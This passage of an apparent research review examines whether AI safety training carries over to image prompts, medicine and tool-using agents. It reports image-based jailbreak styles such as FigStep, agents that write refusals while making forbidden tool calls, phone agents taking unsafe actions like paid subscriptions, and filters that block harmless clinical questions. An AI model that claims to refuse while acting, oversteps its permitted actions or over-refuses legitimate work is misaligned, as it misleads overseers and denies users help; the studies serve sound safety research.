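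The curve may not be specific to images, either. In these tests, LLaVA failed on 98.1% of AdvBench's text prompts before the added safety training, and its safety on text and images improved over the same range of data. Zong and colleagues measured a failure rate of only 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AdvBench. The two teams may have prompted the model differently or used different judges. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the model had almost no refusal on text to carry over, so they measured how many image examples it takes to teach refusal rather than to extend it from text to images.

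Most of the learning took place in the language model. When the researchers kept the projector fixed during DPO on 30,000 examples, the unsafe-answer rate on HarmEval was 1.1%, compared with 0% when they trained the projector too.

### Why text-only training works in some studies

Zong and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on text alone, using the safety examples from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. The model then refused every plain AdvBench request, but it still answered 87.0% of FigStep prompts and 85.1% of harmful instructions about safe images. The second result is more surprising because much of the harm there is in the written instruction, yet having a picture beside the text was enough to stop the new refusals from carrying over.

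Chakraborty and colleagues got nearly the opposite result from the same model. They used unlearning, which trains a model away from particular outputs. For each harmful text prompt, their loss makes the harmful answer less likely and a refusal more likely. A third term keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones:

$$L = -0.5\,L_{\text{harmful}} + L_{\text{refusal}} + L_{\text{unchanged}}$$

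One study applied unlearning to the language model alone, using text and no images. The rate of unsafe answers fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set of attacks that combine images and text, and from 37.5% to 1.8% on another. Unlearning with FigStep images reduced the rates only to 28.5% and 21.0%, and took more than six times as long. Ordinary fine-tuning on a varied set of image attacks did almost as well as text-only unlearning. The researchers concluded that the range of harms in the training data matters more than whether it includes images.

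*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the result on three models that join images to text in different ways. After text-only unlearning, all three gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of FigStep prompts. One of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, had answered 87.0% of the same prompts after Zong and colleagues' text-only training, so the difference between those two results can't come from the encoder, the projector or the test images.

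The difference in training method is the most likely explanation. A model trained to imitate refusals learns to refuse certain prompts, but it may not refuse when the prompt is an image. Unlearning also penalises the harmful answer itself, which the model would write in the same words whether the request was text or an image. The harmless examples in the training data also differed. Zong and colleagues included 5,000 helpful answers to ordinary image questions, which may have taught the model to comply whenever it saw an image, while Chakraborty and colleagues used only text.

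Unlearning may also have caused over-refusal that these studies missed. Both checked that the models could still answer ordinary questions about photographs, but neither reports a test on harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones, such as an image of a written list of steps for baking bread.

The protection was also weaker against other styles of image than against FigStep. Balaji and colleagues made 90 more images of harmful text in 11 styles, including role-play and other languages, and report that these recovered up to 58 to 69% of the behaviour that unlearning had suppressed. This figure may be too high, because one of their two scoring methods counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as unsafe, including nonsense. Elsewhere they give a rate of 19.2% for the same kind of attack, which is still well above the FigStep rates. Transfer to one style of picture therefore doesn't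 guarantee transfer to another.

Transfer from images to text depended more on how the model joins the two. After unlearning on image attacks, all three models were safe on similar attacks. On text prompts about the same harms, InstructBLIP gave unsafe answers 2.8% of the time, IDEFICS 9.7% and LLaVA 13.9%. InstructBLIP passes every image through 32 vectors, while IDEFICS feeds image information into many layers. Restricting the training to the parts of LLaVA that most affected its handling of both images and text cut its rate to 1.4%. Finding those parts required about 50 text prompts, which were not used in training.

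No experiment has varied the amount of joint training on images and text while holding the safety data fixed, so the effect of joint training on transfer is unknown. Researchers could save copies of a model at several points during joint training, train each copy on the same text-only safety examples, and test it with *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which presents matching harmful requests in 24 combinations of text, images, video and audio. The results would show whether refusal extends to each medium gradually, and whether a model needs more joint training to refuse requests that are harmful only when two media are combined.

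## Does safety training carry over to specialised fields and to agents?

General safety training carries over well to medicine in some models and poorly in others. It carries over only partly to agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. Requests in either setting usually use words that were common in the model's training data, unlike requests in Swahili. But recognising the harm may take expert knowledge, and refusing may not be the safe response. A patient who asks about a dangerous drug combination may need a careful answer, and an agent has to avoid taking the harmful action, whatever it writes.

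### Safe answers in medicine

An intensive-care doctor may need to know which infusion rates of two sedatives depress breathing and how to prevent it, though a poisoner could use the same numbers. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 1B, a filter that screens prompts before they reach a model, blocked a question of this kind. The filter caught 98.6% of the paper's harmful medical prompts but also blocked 7.4% of its 1,000 harmless clinical questions. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked only 0.2% of the harmless questions but missed more than half of the harmful prompts.

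A model that refused everything would also score badly on their test, because a model judge rated how well each answer gave safe, useful guidance, such as the general safety principle and advice to see a doctor. Adding Llama Guard to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered the unsafe-answer rate from 1.6% to 0.1%, but it also cut the score for safe guidance from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100.

Some medical harms have little to do with refusal. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) tests models on PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 patient questions that covers misdiagnosis, overconfidence and discrimination as well as dangerous advice. A polite, well-intentioned answer to a question about chest pain could still be unsafe because it is overconfident.

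Models generally seem to do worse where safety takes this kind of judgment. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that models handled hate speech and misinformation much better than requests for professional advice. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), general safety filters often falter on technical jargon in finance, health care and law. In medicine, *CARES* (Chen et al., 2025) found that models answered harmful prompts that had been subtly reworded and refused safe ones with unusual wording.

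### General and medical models

Li and colleagues tested models on 1,100 harmful medical prompts, 110 in each of ten categories. About 40% had a professional pretext, such as a toxicology report. These are some of the unsafe-answer rates:

| Model | Type | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | General, closed | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | General, closed | 4.1% |
| Grok-4.3 | General, closed | 8.7% |
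| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General, open | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General, open | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | General, open | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Medical | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | Medical | 22.6% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | Medical | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Medical | 61.2% |

The low rates for Llama and the GPT models suggest that a model doesn't need special medical training to refuse most of these prompts, although their developers may have included some medical safety examples. Medical models based on Llama 3.1 ranged from almost as safe as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to far less safe. Later fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but the comparison doesn't establish that this happened in UltraMedical, because developers can also build a medical model on a version of Llama that has only been pretrained and would have no refusals to weaken.

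An average for a whole field can hide a failure in one part of it. Grok-4.3 gave unsafe answers to 75.5% of the prompts that presented chemical or biological weapons as a medical matter. These prompts produced about 83 of its roughly 96 unsafe answers. Safety training had transferred to most of medicine but not to this topic, so a single threshold for medicine would describe Grok poorly.

Other comparisons of general and specialised models also give mixed results. *TRIDENT* (2025) tested 19 models against professional codes of ethics in law, finance and medicine. Strong general models met basic expectations, while specialised ones often failed. But *MedRiskEval* (2025) found that MediPhi, a family of small medical models, refused nearly 100% of unsafe prompts, much like the model it was built from. Those prompts came from XSTest, which is not about medicine, so the result shows that general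 safety survived medical training, but not that it transferred to medical requests.

### How many medical safety examples are enough?

*Towards Safe Large Language Models for Medicine* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring how safety in a specialised field changes with the amount of safety training data. It introduced an early version of MedSafetyBench, a test set based on the American Medical Association's nine principles of ethics. The set has 900 harmful medical requests for testing and another 900 with safe answers for training. A language model rated each answer to the test requests from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

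One study fine-tuned three medical models, none of which had been trained to refuse, on general safety examples, medical ones or both. It added examples in steps of 200, up to 900 of one kind or 1,800 of the two combined. Safety improved steadily with the number of examples, and compliance with harmful requests was near the minimum by 1,800. On requests with a lot of medical jargon, for example, Meditron-7B's average compliance rating fell from 2.98 to 1.04.

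The effect seems to grow gradually with the amount of data rather than appear at a threshold, but models given more data also received more training updates. Each model went through its examples three times, with 128 per update, so 200 examples gave about 5 updates and 1,800 gave about 42. The study also didn't test any amount between 0 and 200 examples, the range where general refusal training brings much of its benefit.

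General safety examples also made the models safer on medical requests, but medical examples worked better, even on general requests. In Medalpaca-7B, 900 medical examples lowered the average harmfulness rating on general requests by 2.08, compared with 1.93 for 900 general examples. The medical examples' advantage may therefore come from the quality of their answers rather than their subject. GPT-4 wrote the medical answers, while the older GPT-3.5 wrote the general ones.

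Most requests in this test were openly unethical, such as asking for a fake medical degree, so a model needs little medical knowledge to recognise the problem. General chat models with safety training scored close to 1 with or without jargon, while models without safety training complied more when requests contained jargon. Han and colleagues also checked that fine-tuning hadn't lowered scores on medical exams, but multiple-choice exams don't test whether a model has started refusing patients' ordinary questions.

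Teaching a model what it needs to know to judge safely may take much more data than teaching it to refuse. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 12,000 questions and answers on medical ethics and safety in China. Qwen2.5-32B answered 42.7% correctly, and fine-tuning on their data raised accuracy to at most 50.8%. The questions tested knowledge, so the results don't show how the models would respond to a harmful request.

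In law and finance, *TRIDENT* compares finished models rather than different amounts of safety data, so it can't show how transfer changes with the amount.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Agents act by calling tools, which are functions that do things such as search records or send money. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals. All six models sometimes refused in writing but also made the forbidden call. One model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, but had called tools to retrieve and export the protected data. There were still 219 cases of a written refusal alongside a forbidden call when the models were instructed to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool.

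Some of these models may have changed course rather than contradicted themselves. The researchers scored the written answer only after the last tool call, so a model could have looked up patient records, noticed the problem and then declined to pass them on. If looking at the records was forbidden, that would still be a failure, but a different one from writing a refusal while carrying out the request. Most of the harmful scenarios also used jailbreaks or similar pressure.

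*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared chat and action more directly. The researchers wrote 384 harmful requests in matching versions, one for a model in ordinary chat and others for the same model with tools. Fixed rules marked a tool call as unsafe if, for instance, it requested protected data or skipped a required approval.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all harmful requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat |
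|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command-R-7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

A refusal in chat helps predict how a model will act when it has tools, but sometimes only slightly. Going by the figures, Qwen made an unsafe tool call on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat and 62% of those it hadn't. For Llama, the rates were 23% and 48%. Part of the gap between chat and action may come from wording, because the tool versions of the requests named the tools to use and the chat versions didn't mention any.

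Inside the models, the pattern partly resembles the one in rare languages. The harmfulness score was lower with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and a low score predicted unsafe calls in all five (AUC 0.76 to 0.86). Restoring the score to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using any tool rather than by making its calls safer. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the harmfulness direction in chat made the models refuse more, so the direction may not represent the same thing in these two models as in the others.

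Long tasks may also weaken refusal because the results of tool calls pile up and make the original request less prominent. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) suggests this explanation for its finding that models that accept images refused harmful requests less often when they used tools. Showing the model the request and image again before its final answer recovered some of the lost safety.

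### Training on refusals, testing on actions

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (*Before Retrieval Begins*, 2026) tested whether refusal training carries over to actions. They gave seven small open models a tool for fetching web pages and a set of harmful requests, each with a relevant web address. They then fine-tuned the models on 80 written refusals and 80 answers to harmless requests, none of which involved tools.

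In three models, the share of harmful requests for which the model fetched the page fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points. All three still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of harmless requests, so they had not just stopped using the tool. This is clear evidence that safety training on very few text examples transferred to actions.

The other four models gave no clear result. Two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one used it for fewer of them, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The researchers used one amount of data and one training run per model, so the experiment doesn't show how the effect changes with the amount of data. Fetching a page is also less serious than sending money or deleting files, so the result may not apply to those actions.

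### When inability looks like safety

In tests by Gupta and colleagues, Command-R had the lowest rate of unsafe tool calls, mainly because it rarely used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

A model can give a harmful answer without using a tool. In the web-page experiment, before the refusal training, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests. But it often answered from memory instead, and 67.2% of its responses overall were harmful.

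Researchers can make the opposite mistake in chat by counting a model's reply that it lacks the tools for a task as a refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts such replies as non-refusals unless the model also objects to the harm. Otherwise, a model could appear to become less safe when given tools only because it no longer replies that it lacks them.

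Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, separated bad choices from inability in agents that operate a phone. They collected 700 moments from real use of more than 130 Chinese apps when the next action could be unsafe. For example, a user asks the agent to download a song, and the app demands a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user and the unsafe one is to subscribe, while tapping an empty part of the screen counts as neither.

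The researchers scored 684 of the moments. The first column of figures below gives each agent's score on ordinary phone tasks. The next three cover all the risky moments, and the last covers only the 192 in which the user had given a harmful instruction.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks | Safe | Unsafe | No useful action | Unsafe, harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 33.3% |
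| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 69.8% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7% | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 67.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 46.4% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 10.4% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7% | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 7.8% |

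AutoGLM avoided unsafe actions 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than Gemini, but it chose the safe action only 19.0% of the time and usually did nothing useful. The two agents would appear about equally safe on a test that counted only harmful outcomes. AutoGLM's apparent safety could disappear if its developers trained it to use the interface correctly.

### Could safety fall and then recover?

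These results suggest the same hypothesis for new fields as for rare languages, that a model that can barely do a task may be less safe than one that can't do it at all. Safety could then fall and recover as ability grows. The rate of unsafe actions is:

$$U = a(1 - s)$$

Let *a* be the share of risky moments at which the agent takes either the safe or the unsafe action, and *s* the share of those actions that are safe. Suppose *s* stays at 50% while *a* rises from 20% to 80%. Unsafe actions then rise from 10% to 40% of risky moments. If the agent's judgment later improves and *s* reaches 95% while *a* stays at 80%, unsafe actions fall to 4%. Both *a* and *s* can change gradually, so safety can fall and then recover without a threshold.

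The phone agents' results fit this pattern, but only one agent represents the low end of ability. On harmful instructions, the weakest agent acted unsafely 33% of the time, the next four 46% to 70%, and the top three 8% to 28%. MobileAgent and Claude scored almost the same on ordinary tasks, yet their unsafe rates were 68.8% and 10.4%. Ability can't explain that difference, but safety training may. The scoring also counts most attempts to continue with a harmful instruction as unsafe, even if the agent would have failed to carry it out.

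Inability doesn't fully explain AutoGLM's low rate of unsafe actions either. When AutoGLM took a relevant action, that action was safe 67% of the time, compared with 20% for GELab-Zero. If AutoGLM had acted as often as GELab-Zero, with the same 67% of its actions safe, its overall rate of unsafe actions would have been about 17%, still well below GELab-Zero's 41.5%.

Tang and colleagues provide better evidence for the first half of the hypothesis. They made five capable models less able by hiding the screenshots on up to 200 of the moments. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while failures to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Among the relevant actions that remained, about 82% were safe, compared with 80% before, so the models had become less harmful without choosing any better. Restoring the screenshots would therefore increase unsafe actions, as the hypothesis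 predicts for growing ability. However, a capable model that can't see the screen may behave differently from one that has never learned to use a phone.

A similar rise may have occurred in Amharic, where Olmo gave more unsafe answers after training that probably improved its command of the language. The evidence is weaker in medicine. Li and colleagues argue that medical fine-tuning makes unsafe answers more specific and easier to act on, but in their overall figures, 77% to 91% of the medical models' unsafe answers were concrete enough to act on, compared with 78% to 94% for general open models.

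Tang and colleagues compared finished agents from different developers rather than following one agent as its ability grew, so their results don't provide a dose-response curve. To produce one, researchers could train a single agent on increasing numbers of harmless phone tasks while keeping its safety training fixed, and record safe, unsafe and useless actions at each stage. A second set of runs could add safety examples in proportion to the phone tasks. If unsafe actions rose and then fell in the first set, growing ability alone could restore safety. If they fell only in the second, the recovery would depend on the added safety training.
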